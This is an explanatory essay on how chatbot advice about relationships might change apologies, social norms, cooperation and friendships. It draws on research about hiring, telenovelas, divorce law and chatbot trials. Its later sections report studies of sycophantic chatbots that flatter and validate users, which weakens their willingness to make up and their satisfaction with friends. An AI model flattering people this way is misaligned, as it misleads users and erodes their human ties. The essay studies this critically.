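Evidence from hiring suggests what happens once readers become suspicious. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave some of its workers a tool that wrote cover letters for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52% after the tool was introduced. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, and employers could not see which ones. The correlation also fell for the other letters, so people who wrote a careful letter themselves got less credit for it.

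Some of those other letters may also have come from AI, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same website to estimate what would happen if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability. In the model, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. By analogy, considerate people on a dating app would lose some of their advantage over inconsiderate ones.

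The comparison works better for some messages than for others. An average job on the website attracted about 50 bids, so employers could notice that the letters had all become good at once. The drop was larger among experienced employers. A woman with thirty opening lines in her inbox is in a similar position. A man who gets one apology a year from his brother has few others to compare it with, but he can draw on a lifetime of knowing his brother.

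That kind of knowledge probably becomes more important as messages become less informative. Employers on Freelancer.com began to rely more on workers' records, which favours established workers over newcomers. A similar shift in relationships would favour old friends over new acquaintances, and turning up in person over writing. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a messy, specific, slightly awkward message may now be the more honest one. Awkwardness would stop being a useful sign of honesty once people started asking chatbots to imitate it.

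### Both sides of a quarrel

When both partners ask for advice about a quarrel, the result depends on what each is told, even though they are not competing. Suppose each partner apologises after a quarrel with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Neither apologises in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of quarrels. The table shows what happens if advice changes a partner's probability by 0.1, an invented figure.

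| Effect of the advice | Probabilities of apologising | Neither apologises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% |
| Discourages one partner | 0.4 and 0.5 | 30% |
| Discourages both | 0.4 and 0.4 | 36% |
| Encourages one partner | 0.6 and 0.5 | 20% |
| Encourages both | 0.6 and 0.6 | 16% |

Discouraging the first partner adds five percentage points to the chance that both stay silent, and discouraging the second adds six. The second partner's silence matters only if the first is silent too, which the advice to the first has made more likely. Encouraging the second partner helps slightly less than encouraging the first, because the first is already more likely to speak.

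Most of the difference between 16% and 36% comes from the direction of the advice, and very little comes from partners sharing an adviser. Suppose half of all people have an adviser who encourages apology and half have one who discourages it. If the partners in every couple have opposite advisers, neither apologises in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of quarrels. If the partners in every couple share an adviser, the figure is 16% for half the couples and 36% for the rest, or 26% on average. Sharing an adviser therefore raises the figure by two percentage points, while moving everyone from the encouraging adviser to the discouraging one raises it by twenty. In a country with a million quarrels a week, the twenty-point rise would mean 200,000 more quarrels a week in which neither partner apologises.

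Cheng and colleagues found that affirming answers left people less willing to apologise than critical ones did, but nobody has measured how much ordinary chatbot advice changes the chance of a real apology. More apologies are not always better. Advice to make the first move would be wrong for a woman whose husband has hit her. If only one partner uses the chatbot, encouragement to apologise could also make that partner the one who always does.

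Suspicion about who wrote an apology could cancel the benefit of encouraging people to apologise more. Suppose a couple makes up whenever at least one partner offers an apology that the other accepts. If each partner apologises with probability 0.5 and people accept 90% of apologies, couples make up after about 70% of quarrels. If chatbots raise the probability of apologising to 0.6, but doubts about who wrote the words lower the acceptance rate to 70%, couples make up after only about 66% of quarrels.

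### When it helps to use the same words

In some messages, being clear matters more than being heartfelt. A man who writes "I'm really busy this month" after two dates may be busy or may not want a third, and the woman who receives the message has to guess which. If most people who didn't want another date wrote "I enjoyed meeting you, but I don't want to take this further", the people they were dating wouldn't have to guess, and it wouldn't matter much that a chatbot had supplied the sentence.

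Consent is a more serious case. Asking before a first kiss is less awkward if both people expect the question. If both have also learned that "maybe" means no, they are less likely to have a misunderstanding that could badly hurt one of them.

A system that advises many people could help them settle on such conventions. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching answers, copies of the same model matched more than twice as often as people did. Asked for any positive number, the models chose 1 about 6% of the time, compared with 79% when they had to match a partner. But the experiment only shows how models coordinate with each other, and no known study has tested whether chatbots' stock phrases prevent misunderstandings between people. A phrase also helps only if both people know it. Someone who has never used a chatbot might take "I need to honour my boundaries" as an accusation.

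Apologies need to be both clear and sincere. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite Aaron Lazare, who says an effective apology identifies who wronged whom, acknowledges in detail what happened, recognises the harm, and affirms that the behaviour broke a social norm. If everyone learned this list from the same chatbot, people could more easily tell a real apology from "I'm sorry you feel that way". Apologies would be no less sincere, as long as people still had to work out for themselves what to say for each item.

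## How private advice could change public norms

A norm consists largely of what people expect of one another, so it is not obvious how advice that only one person sees could change it. If a chatbot tells a woman that she need not spend every Christmas with her husband's parents, her mother-in-law, who hasn't seen the advice, will still expect her to come.

### Two routes from a private answer to a public norm

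The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two expectations behind a norm. An empirical expectation is the belief that others follow the norm, and a normative expectation is the belief that others think one ought to follow it (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019, *Nudging with Care*). The "others" are the people whose views matter to the person deciding.

If the woman visits because she believes it is her duty whatever others do, a chatbot might persuade her that it isn't, but that would change only her own mind, not a norm.

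Private advice can affect a norm in two ways. First, it can change what some people do, and others then see the new behaviour. If three families on a street follow a chatbot's advice to stay at home one Christmas, the neighbours will notice, even if they don't know about the advice. Second, a user can mistake the chatbot's view for what everyone thinks. If it tells her "It's completely normal for couples to want their own Christmas", she may believe this claim about other people because she knows the chatbot learned from an enormous amount of writing. Her expectations then change without any change in the people around her.

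What people see others do probably influences them more than what they hear others approve of. Bicchieri and Dimant report that people who learn that a behaviour is common tend to conclude that others approve of it, but those who learn that others approve of it don't necessarily conclude that it is common. When the two conflict, people usually follow what others do, which is why they ignore a sign against littering in a street full of rubbish. It also matters whose behaviour it is. In Bicchieri's work on sanitation in India, family and close friends influenced people's decisions but neighbours did not. A chatbot's statements about "most couples" may be too remote to outweigh the influence of one close relative.

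Much of what happens in relationships is hard to see. Bicchieri and Mercier use sexual conduct as an example in *Norm and Beliefs*. Many people may privately reject a norm and secretly break it, but because they all support it in public, each believes that the others agree with it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

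A chatbot with accurate information could correct such a mistake by telling each landlord what the others think. It could also create one. Suppose it convinces 1,000 women that the Christmas visit is unreasonable, but each still goes because she expects disapproval if she doesn't. Each sees a full table and concludes that she is the only one with doubts. The norm looks as strong as before, although hardly anybody believes in it, and it could collapse quickly once a few women stay away.

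An experiment in a Mexican town suggests that a message's effect depends heavily on whether people hear it in private or in public. Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, compared residents who listened privately to a radio drama about violence against women with residents who listened in public. Private listening had no detectable effect, but public listening increased rejection of the violence, apparently because people knew that their neighbours had heard the programme too. *What's in a norm* (2009) defends a related finding, that a radio drama about reconciliation changed listeners' behaviour and their perceptions of social norms, but not their personal beliefs. If chatbots instead change beliefs but not perceptions of norms, they might alter norms less than their number of users suggests. However, private listening is an imperfect stand-in for a private conversation,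 because a radio drama cannot respond to its listeners.

Some direct evidence concerns one norm, the acceptability of confiding in a chatbot. In a trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for five days. Afterwards, their approval of people using chatbots this way had risen on the study's rating scales by 0.74 points for sharing intimate information, 0.47 for seeking friendship and 0.17 for seeking advice. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice. The questions also measured what participants themselves found acceptable, whereas in Bicchieri's terms a norm changes only when people come to believe that others find the behaviour acceptable too.

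### How one change of mind could become a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed that a group's behavior can depend heavily on a single person. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to any choice that gets easier as more people make it.

Suppose 100 couples in a town spend every Christmas with the husband's parents. One couple has a threshold of 0, so they will stay at home whatever others do. Two couples have a threshold of 2, meaning they will stay at home once two other couples do, and the rest have thresholds of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99. The first couple stays at home, but the other 99 keep visiting because each needs more than one example.

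Now suppose a chatbot reassures one of the couples with a threshold of 2, and their threshold falls to 1. The next year they stay at home as well. Two examples are enough for the other couple with a threshold of 2, three are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 stay at home.

The two versions of the town are almost identical, yet the norm survives in one and disappears in the other. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. Whether a norm survived or collapsed after chatbots arrived would therefore not show how many minds the chatbots had changed.

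The example proves that a small push can have a large effect, but it is no evidence that any real norm is so finely balanced. If five couples already had a threshold of 1, lowering one more threshold would not change the outcome. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, call evenly spaced thresholds empirically implausible.

Granovetter also gave a rule for any set of thresholds:

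*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

Here r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. Change stops when the two are equal. The table applies this rule to a bell-shaped (normal) distribution of thresholds, using invented figures.

| Average threshold | Standard deviation | Couples who end up staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | about 4 in 100 |
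| 24 | 12 | nearly all |
| 25 | 13 | nearly all |

In the second row, every couple needs one fewer example than in the first, as might happen if they had all received the same mild reassurance. In the third row, the average is the same as in the first, but couples differ slightly more, so more of them move early. Advice that made people more alike could therefore preserve a norm that would otherwise have changed, because the few couples who would have gone first would no longer do so.

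These figures are close to a tipping point, and people do not follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 right at the tipping point. When individuals followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups changed almost completely and the others stalled. When individuals deviated from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, all the groups changed. Groups of 1,000 changed even faster, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. In a whole society, one person's threshold rarely determines the outcome, and people's general willingness matters more. A chatbot that millions of people consult could shift that general willingness, while a single persuasive friend could not.

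All these models assume that people can see how many others have acted. People can see that a family is absent at Christmas, but not that a couple has stopped reading each other's messages, so the couple's decision may influence nobody.

### Do break-ups spread between friends?

If one couple's separation makes their friends more likely to separate, a chatbot's advice could affect many people who never consult one. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do, Unless Everyone Else Is Doing It Too* (McDermott, Fowler and Christakis, 2013) looked for such an effect in the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people from a Massachusetts town for decades and recorded the names of some of their friends. Participants were 75% more likely to divorce if a friend had divorced, and 33% more likely if a friend's friend had.

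Influence is only one possible explanation. People choose friends who resemble them, so two friends may both have had doubts about marriage from the start. They also share surroundings, and a factory closure could strain both marriages. The researchers accounted for earlier marital status, but Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed that such data generally cannot separate influence from similarity when some relevant traits are unrecorded. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) made the same point by applying similar methods to American teenagers. They found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends, although one friend's height does not affect another's.

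How far the effects of advice could spread depends on whether one break-up causes others among friends, or whether friends' break-ups cluster only because friends are alike. Suppose chatbots cause 1,000 extra break-ups. If friends are merely alike, the total stays at 1,000. If each break-up causes an average of 0.2 more among friends, the first 1,000 lead to 200 more, those lead to 40, and the total approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1,250. If each causes an average of 0.5 more, the total approaches 2,000. Some influence is plausible, because a friend's divorce can show people what divorce is like and who disapproves of it, but the size of that influence is unknown.

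### What television did to families

Advice columns are probably the closest precedent for chatbots, but no known study has measured whether they changed how readers lived. The evidence on television is better because television often reached some places years before others, so researchers could compare places with and without it.

The Brazilian network Globo's telenovelas, or evening serials, drew a huge audience, and most of their leading women had no children or only one. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare areas before and after they began to receive Globo's signal. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5%. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years. Parents in areas with the signal were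 also much more likely to name their children after current characters, which suggests that the serials had an influence beyond that of simply having a television.

*Television and Divorce* (Chong and La Ferrara, 2009) used the same approach and found that the share of women who were divorced or separated rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points when Globo's signal arrived. That is a small change, but it amounts to many women in a country the size of Brazil. The main weakness of both studies is that Globo did not choose places at random. It may have expanded first into areas that were already changing, although the researchers checked for this and found little sign of it.

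Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, as some of them got cable television. In the villages that got cable, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, less likely to prefer sons and more likely to take part in household decisions. They also had fewer children. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with five years of schooling.

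The women might only have learned from television which answers an interviewer from the city would approve of. That would explain the change in stated attitudes, but not the fall in births. Even then, they would have learned something about what other people consider acceptable, which is a normative expectation, though perhaps not one held by anyone in their village.

A third case shows how easily such evidence can mislead. MTV's series *16 and Pregnant*, which began in June 2009, followed American teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the next year and a half. The whole country got the series at once, so they compared areas where MTV had already been popular with areas where it hadn't.

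In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) reanalysed the data. When they allowed birth rates to follow different trends in areas with different ethnic composition or unemployment, the effect disappeared. They also found an "effect" in years long before the series existed. Teenage births had apparently been falling at different rates in the two kinds of area for other reasons.

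Chatbots resemble the MTV series more than Globo, because ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at about the same time. Comparing divorce rates between places with many chatbot users and places with few could mislead researchers, because heavy users are probably younger, richer and more urban, and their divorce rates were already following different trends.

### How a chatbot differs from a soap opera

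Brazilian families often watched telenovelas together and discussed them with neighbours the next day, and everyone knew that the others had also seen the heroine leave her husband. A chatbot creates no such shared knowledge, so it is less able to change expectations directly, as the Mexican experiment suggests. Its effect on norms depends more on users visibly acting on its advice or quoting it to one another.

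Unlike a television serial, a chatbot can respond to objections. If a woman says her mother would never speak to her again if she left, a chatbot can suggest what to say to her mother, or concede that staying might be wiser. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) hypothesize that this responsiveness could make chatbots more influential than social media feeds, which mainly select from existing posts. But because a chatbot can also give way to objections, it might help some women defy a norm and others accept it.

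Globo broadcast the same small families to everyone, while a chatbot's answer depends on what each user tells it. When those answers lean the same way, as earlier evidence on individual choice suggests they often do, they could still push many people in one direction. People might not notice, because each user would see only advice about her own family. Researchers could watch old telenovelas and count the heroines' children, but Li and colleagues point out that a tailored conversation may be visible mainly to the user and the provider.

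The last difference is speed. Globo's writers needed months to make a new serial, and viewers remembered the old ones. A company can change its AI's answers for every user overnight, but norms may not change as quickly. Bicchieri and Mercier observe that laws change conduct more successfully when they stay fairly close to what people already accept. For example, a mayor of Bogotá banned guns only at weekends because he thought people would more readily comply with a moderate rule. Advice may also fail if it is too far from what a user's family would tolerate, since the user has to face them.

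### When a chatbot decides who deserves help

Norms also govern whom people help. A man may ask a chatbot whether his sister was wrong to refuse a loan to a cousin who never repays anyone. If many people accepted the chatbot's verdicts on such questions, society could adopt its standard for what makes someone a good person.

To explore this possibility, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help a person with a good or bad reputation. The models had to label the potential helper "good" or "bad". Nearly all of them called people good for helping someone with a good reputation and bad for refusing. Their answers differed when the other person had a bad reputation.

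The researchers then simulated a population of 100 in which the helper loses 1 point and the other person gains 5. People could always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation, and they tended to copy whichever strategy scored highest. The table shows the approximate share of encounters that ended in help under four standards. Under all four, helping a good person is approved of and refusing one is disapproved of.

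| Standard | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Encounters ending in help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread. Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing, a range in which people help in 50% to 75% of encounters. Newer models were generally closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

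These figures apply only when everyone agrees about who is good. When people in the simulation held private opinions of one another, cooperation under Llama's standard fell almost to zero. Suppose Ana thinks Bruno is bad and refuses to help him, but Carla thinks he is good. Carla then considers Ana bad and refuses to help her, and Ana's friends turn against Carla. Models whose standards were close to image score did better in these conditions, because image score doesn't take into account the reputation of the person who needs help.

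For chatbots, it is probably more realistic to assume that people form their opinions privately. Two sisters who quarrel may each describe the other to a chatbot as selfish and each receive sympathy. Their opinions of each other would then diverge, and the standard that works best when everyone agrees would do the most harm.

The simulation shows that small differences between reasonable-sounding judgements can have very different results once a whole population shares them. It does not show that chatbots reduce cooperation, because it assumes that everybody consults the same model and fully adopts its verdicts. Real people have their own knowledge of the people involved and often ignore advice. Pires and colleagues also did not put the same cases to people, so the models' standards might be better or worse than the ones people already use.

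Asking a model to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did may not help. When the researchers tried this, two of the models they describe moved towards shunning, the least cooperative standard. When they told the models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image score, which is a good choice if opinions are private but a poor one if they are public.

### Faster change or frozen norms?

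Even without chatbots, norms have changed at very different speeds. Smoking in public became unacceptable within a few years in many places, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that other norms last for very long periods even when they do harm. Chatbots could plausibly speed up or slow down changes in norms.

Private advice from a chatbot could speed up changes in norms because a dissenter no longer needs a local ally. A young man whose whole village expects him to marry his cousin can now ask a chatbot, instead of having to find someone who would tell him that he could refuse. If the chatbot makes thousands of people like him willing to refuse after fewer others have, and does so at about the same time, enough of them may refuse for the others to notice. Faster change isn't necessarily improvement, since the same process could weaken an expectation that adult children look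 after frail parents.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI could instead freeze society's values. Norms change partly because people put pressure on one another. For example, a daughter argues with her father about whom she may marry, and he later argues with his brother. If the daughter talks to an AI system instead, neither argument happens. As more of people's relationships are with AI, they may feel less pressure to change. The paper presents this as speculation, and its subject is AI companions, systems with which people form lasting bonds. But someone who asks a chatbot one question before confronting her father may put more pressure on him.

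Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a mathematical version of the worry. In their model, circumstances change steadily and people's values follow with a delay. Each person has an AI assistant with a picture of that person's values, and it pulls the person towards that picture with strength α. The assistant updates the picture at speed λ. Because the picture is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls people towards their own past. Their equations imply a simple result for one person and one assistant:

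*Delay with the assistant ÷ delay without it = 1 + α/λ*

Suppose a man's ideas about fatherhood lag ten years behind changing circumstances when he has no assistant. If he has an assistant whose pull on him equals its updating speed, they lag by twenty years. If it updates five times as fast as it pulls, they lag by twelve. In this model, every assistant slows change, but one that updates faster slows it less.

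That conclusion follows from the assumption that the assistant can only pull people back towards values they already held. A real chatbot can tell the man about fathers unlike any he has met. Keeping up with circumstances is also an advantage in the model, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change in society can be morally necessary.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single shared chatbot could stop a whole population's opinions from changing. Suppose a chatbot learns from its users that most people expect a man to pay on a first date. It tells users this, they become more convinced and repeat it, and the developers train the next version on what the users say. The chatbot and its users then treat the same opinion, repeated back to them, as new evidence.

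In their model, one chatbot and N − 1 people try to estimate a quantity, and the people talk only to the chatbot. The chatbot gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. They settle permanently on a wrong answer if:

*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. That condition looks easy to meet, but the model leaves out everything people learn from one another, which is much of how norms work. The model also concerns beliefs that can be true or false, whereas a belief about what most people expect can start out wrong and become true because people act on it.

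Qiu and colleagues also studied a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. As they had predicted, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new versions of ChatGPT came out, and it stayed lower. But in some cases variety increased over time. A new version can attract different users or different tasks, so the drops are weak evidence that people's values had become fixed.

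The two forecasts could both come true, one after the other. Where local norms differ greatly from a chatbot's default advice, the advice could weaken them quickly. Once people's expectations matched the default, the chatbot would give them little reason to change further, and its developers would see users who seemed satisfied. A norm might then last until the company changed the default or people began to disagree with one another again. This sequence is conjecture, and its second half would be hard to detect, because a norm sustained by a chatbot's advice would look the same as one people were content to keep.

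## What social fabric means, and whether AI advice damages it

Social fabric means the ties, mutual help, trust and habits of repairing quarrels that people in a society rely on. Someone who says it is fraying may only mean that other people no longer share their way of life. Nobody can measure it as one thing, but its parts are easier to observe.

| Part | What researchers could observe | What would count as damage |
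|---|---|---|
| Ties | How many people someone can confide in, and how close they feel to them | More people have nobody to confide in, though they want somebody |
| Help | Whom people turned to when they were last ill, short of money or unhappy | More people go without help they need |
| Reciprocity | Whether people who receive help also give it | More people take help without returning it, or stop asking because they expect a refusal |
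| Trust | Whether people rely on friends and relatives, and whether these prove reliable | People stop relying on those who would not have let them down |
| Repair | How many quarrels end with both sides on good terms | More quarrels end in lasting breaks that both sides regret |

A decline in one of these is not always damage. If a man stops lending money to a cousin who never repays it, help and trust have both fallen, but only the cousin is worse off. One can also fall while another rises. If a woman leaves a husband who kept her from seeing her sisters, she loses her tie to him but regains her ties to them.

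Averages can hide the worst damage. Suppose 100 people each have four others they can confide in. If everyone loses one confidant, the average falls to three, and everyone still has someone to confide in. If 25 people lose all four, the average also falls to three, but those 25 people have no one.

### Stable marriages and healthy ones

Divorce rates, which people who worry about social fabric often cite, measure only whether marriages last. A couple who stay together because the wife is afraid to leave counts the same as a happy couple.

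American divorce law provides the best-known evidence on the difference. In most states, someone who wanted a divorce once had to prove that their spouse was at fault or get the spouse's agreement. A California law signed in 1969 introduced unilateral divorce, which let either spouse divorce without the other's consent, and many other states followed.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, compared 36 states and the District of Columbia, which adopted unilateral divorce at different times, with 14 states that had it already or never adopted it. Female suicide fell by an average of 8% to 10% over the 20 years after a reform, or about five deaths a year per million women, and the fall grew with time. Suicide had not been falling unusually fast in the reforming states beforehand. The drop was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, which would fit a cause related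 to marriage. They found no clear effect on men.

They also used two national surveys, from 1976 and 1985, that asked couples how they settled conflicts. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent towards his wife fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 in the others. Relative to the other states, the rate in the reforming states therefore fell by 4.2 points, about a third of the 11.7% average.

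Easier divorce could reduce violence by ending violent marriages. It could also improve marriages that continue, because a wife who can leave is in a stronger position to demand better treatment. Stevenson and Wolfers think both happened. The share of people who were married fell by only 1% to 2% in the decade after a reform, which seems too little to explain such a large drop in violence. If they are right, many marriages became safer in ways that marriage statistics would not show.

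Stevenson and Wolfers' evidence on violence is weaker than their evidence on suicide, partly because 31 states had already changed their divorce laws before the 1976 survey. They also found that about 10% fewer women were killed by their partners, but they acknowledge that these killings may have started to fall before the reforms.

### The dispute over the divorce estimates

Later researchers have questioned the suicide result as well. The original method compares each state that changes its law with other states in the same years, including some that reformed earlier. The earlier reformers make a poor comparison if the effect of their reforms is still growing.

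Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022), in *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, used a newer method that avoids such comparisons. They estimated that female suicide fell by about 15%, but when they controlled for other differences between states, the estimate shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. They found no significant effect on killings by partners. They reproduced the domestic violence result, but only with the original method.

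They conclude that the laws brought women no net benefit, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. Their 7% estimate is close to the 8% that Stevenson and Wolfers found with controls. The newer analysis leaves much more doubt about whether the effect is real, but that isn't evidence that it is zero.

Other reanalyses have also had mixed results. Uhr and Moura (2026), in *Doubly robust local projections difference-in-differences*, still found a fall using several newer methods, but its estimated size varied between methods. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference*, tested whether the original kind of analysis is reliable for these data. The result was inconclusive, partly because only 49 states were usable and some of them reformed in a year when no other state did.

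*The California Effect* (Hoehn-Velasco, Penglase and colleagues, 2024) reports that the suicide study is one of four well-known studies of family policy whose results weaken, and in most cases lose significance, when California is left out. Stevenson and Wolfers had reported that leaving out any single state made little difference. *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) estimates by far the largest effect on suicide for California and Iowa, the states that reformed in 1970. California also legalised abortion and shortened the waiting period for divorce in 1969, so researchers cannot easily tell which change mattered.

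The IZA World of Labor review *Should divorce be easier or harder?* finds a "weak" case for easy unilateral divorce. It counts better marriages and less domestic violence among the benefits, but also reports some evidence of long-term harm to children. Calling the case weak seems fair, because the size of the benefit is uncertain and a gain for one spouse can come with a loss for third parties.

The divorce rate can also mislead because it leaves out couples who separate without divorcing. *Trapped in Purgatory?* (2025) found that unilateral divorce laws increased divorce but reduced separation, especially among less educated women. Some couples who stayed legally married under the old laws had therefore already separated, and separated women were worse off financially than divorced ones.

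A chatbot can change what someone believes about her options. If a wife learns from a chatbot that she could afford to leave, she may insist on better treatment and stay. Her marriage would improve, but the divorce rate would not show it. A chatbot that persuaded frightened people to stay would keep the divorce rate low while doing harm. So neither a rise nor a fall in break-ups would by itself show that AI advice had damaged the social fabric.

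### What asking a friend does besides producing advice

Suppose Maria discovers that her husband has hidden a debt from her, and she asks her friend Joan whether to forgive him. Joan's advice may be mediocre, but she now knows about the trouble, so she may call next week or offer her spare room. Maria owes Joan the same attention in return, which makes it easier for Joan to ask for it when Joan's son drops out of college. Maria has also shown that she trusts Joan, which may bring them closer.

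Joan also knows the husband. She may remember that he once hid losing his job, or that he has quietly paid for his mother's care for years. She will see him at dinner on Saturday, which gives her a reason to be fair to him.

A chatbot could give Maria better advice than Joan would and provide none of this. Bertina and Shakeri argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) that people can feel understood and supported by a chatbot even though no person behind it is committed to them or answerable for the advice. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much a friendship gains from one conversation about a debt, or loses without it.

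The loss depends on whether the chatbot replaces the conversation with Joan or comes before it. If Maria uses a chatbot to calm down and then rings Joan, she may explain herself better and lose nothing. If the chatbot's answer satisfies her, Joan may never hear about the debt.

Replacement can also unbalance a friendship. Suppose Maria and Joan each bring the other ten problems a year. If only Maria starts taking four of hers to a chatbot, she brings Joan six while Joan still brings her ten. Joan may begin to feel like a burden and share fewer of her problems, even though she has never used a chatbot.

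Confiding in Joan also has real drawbacks for Maria. Joan might repeat the story to people who know the husband, or go on disliking him years after Maria has forgiven him. Some people avoid asking friends for exactly these reasons, and a chatbot lets them get advice without these risks.

### Five studies of a flattering adviser

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one was one of five studies involving 3,075 Americans in total. Together, the studies are the most direct evidence on whether a chatbot can compete with friends and family. The numbers in brackets are differences in standard deviations.

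| Study | Participants | What they did | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated what support they would want from an AI or from someone close | Wanted more emotional support (0.77) and validation (0.64) from people, but about as much information from either |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Got more emotional support (0.54) and validation (0.73) from the sycophantic one, but no more information |
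| 3 | 592 | Had a similar conversation, then imagined raising the problem with someone close | After the sycophantic chatbot, expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more that they had talked about it enough (0.26) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none | With the sycophantic chatbot, were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and were less satisfied with their social lives (0.20) |
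| 5 | 500 | Tried all three chatbots without labels | 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one |

People said they wanted sympathy and validation mainly from those close to them, but a flattering chatbot provided plenty of both. Study 3 suggests how the chatbot could replace friends, since people who feel they have talked about a problem enough have less reason to raise it with a friend. But the study measured expectations and did not check whether the conversations with friends took place or how they went.

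In the three-week trial, participants could choose among 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week they rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. Their preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

The sycophantic chatbot's users were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 against 5.70). Yet the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and they did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while with the sycophantic chatbot the margin was only 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that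 friends seemed less satisfying because the chatbot came so close to making people feel as understood as their friends did. That is plausible, but the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction.

These effects are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference. The researchers had also listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They mostly chose topics that involved doing something questionable, because flattery would matter most there. The difference might be smaller for everyday questions and larger after years of use.

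A bigger limitation is that the trial compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. If people with no chatbot would have averaged 5.70, flattery made them less satisfied, but if they would have averaged 5.51, the sycophantic chatbot did no harm and the neutral one did some good. The trial had a group without AI that could have settled this, but its members took only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones that measured satisfaction and the inclination to seek advice. The main text reports no comparison with that group on outcomes the last survey did cover, such as feeling understood by other people.

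The trial therefore shows that flattery has a small effect, but leaves open whether talking to a chatbot has one. It also covers only some parts of social fabric. It found a change in how people felt about their social interactions and whom they were inclined to ask, but no change in how much time they spent with others. It didn't measure whether participants helped or trusted their friends less. The best evidence on repairing relationships still comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that people were less willing to make up after receiving affirming answers than after receiving critical ones.

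In Study 5, people who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say the chatbot they chose gave the most useful advice. If people choose a chatbot for sympathy, it is competing with friends at something friends are unusually good at, and people would not return to their friends for these conversations just because the friends gave better advice.

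### The case that AI advice strengthens ties

A chatbot doesn't replace a conversation with a friend if the person would otherwise have asked nobody. There may be many such people, since 13% of American adults in the YouGov survey had told a chatbot something they had told no human. Bertina and Shakeri point out that counselling is expensive, and that shame, fear of judgement and lack of time keep people from asking others. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out for being gay has good reason not to test their reaction by asking. If a chatbot helps him work out which aunt he can safely tell, he gains a person he can confide in.

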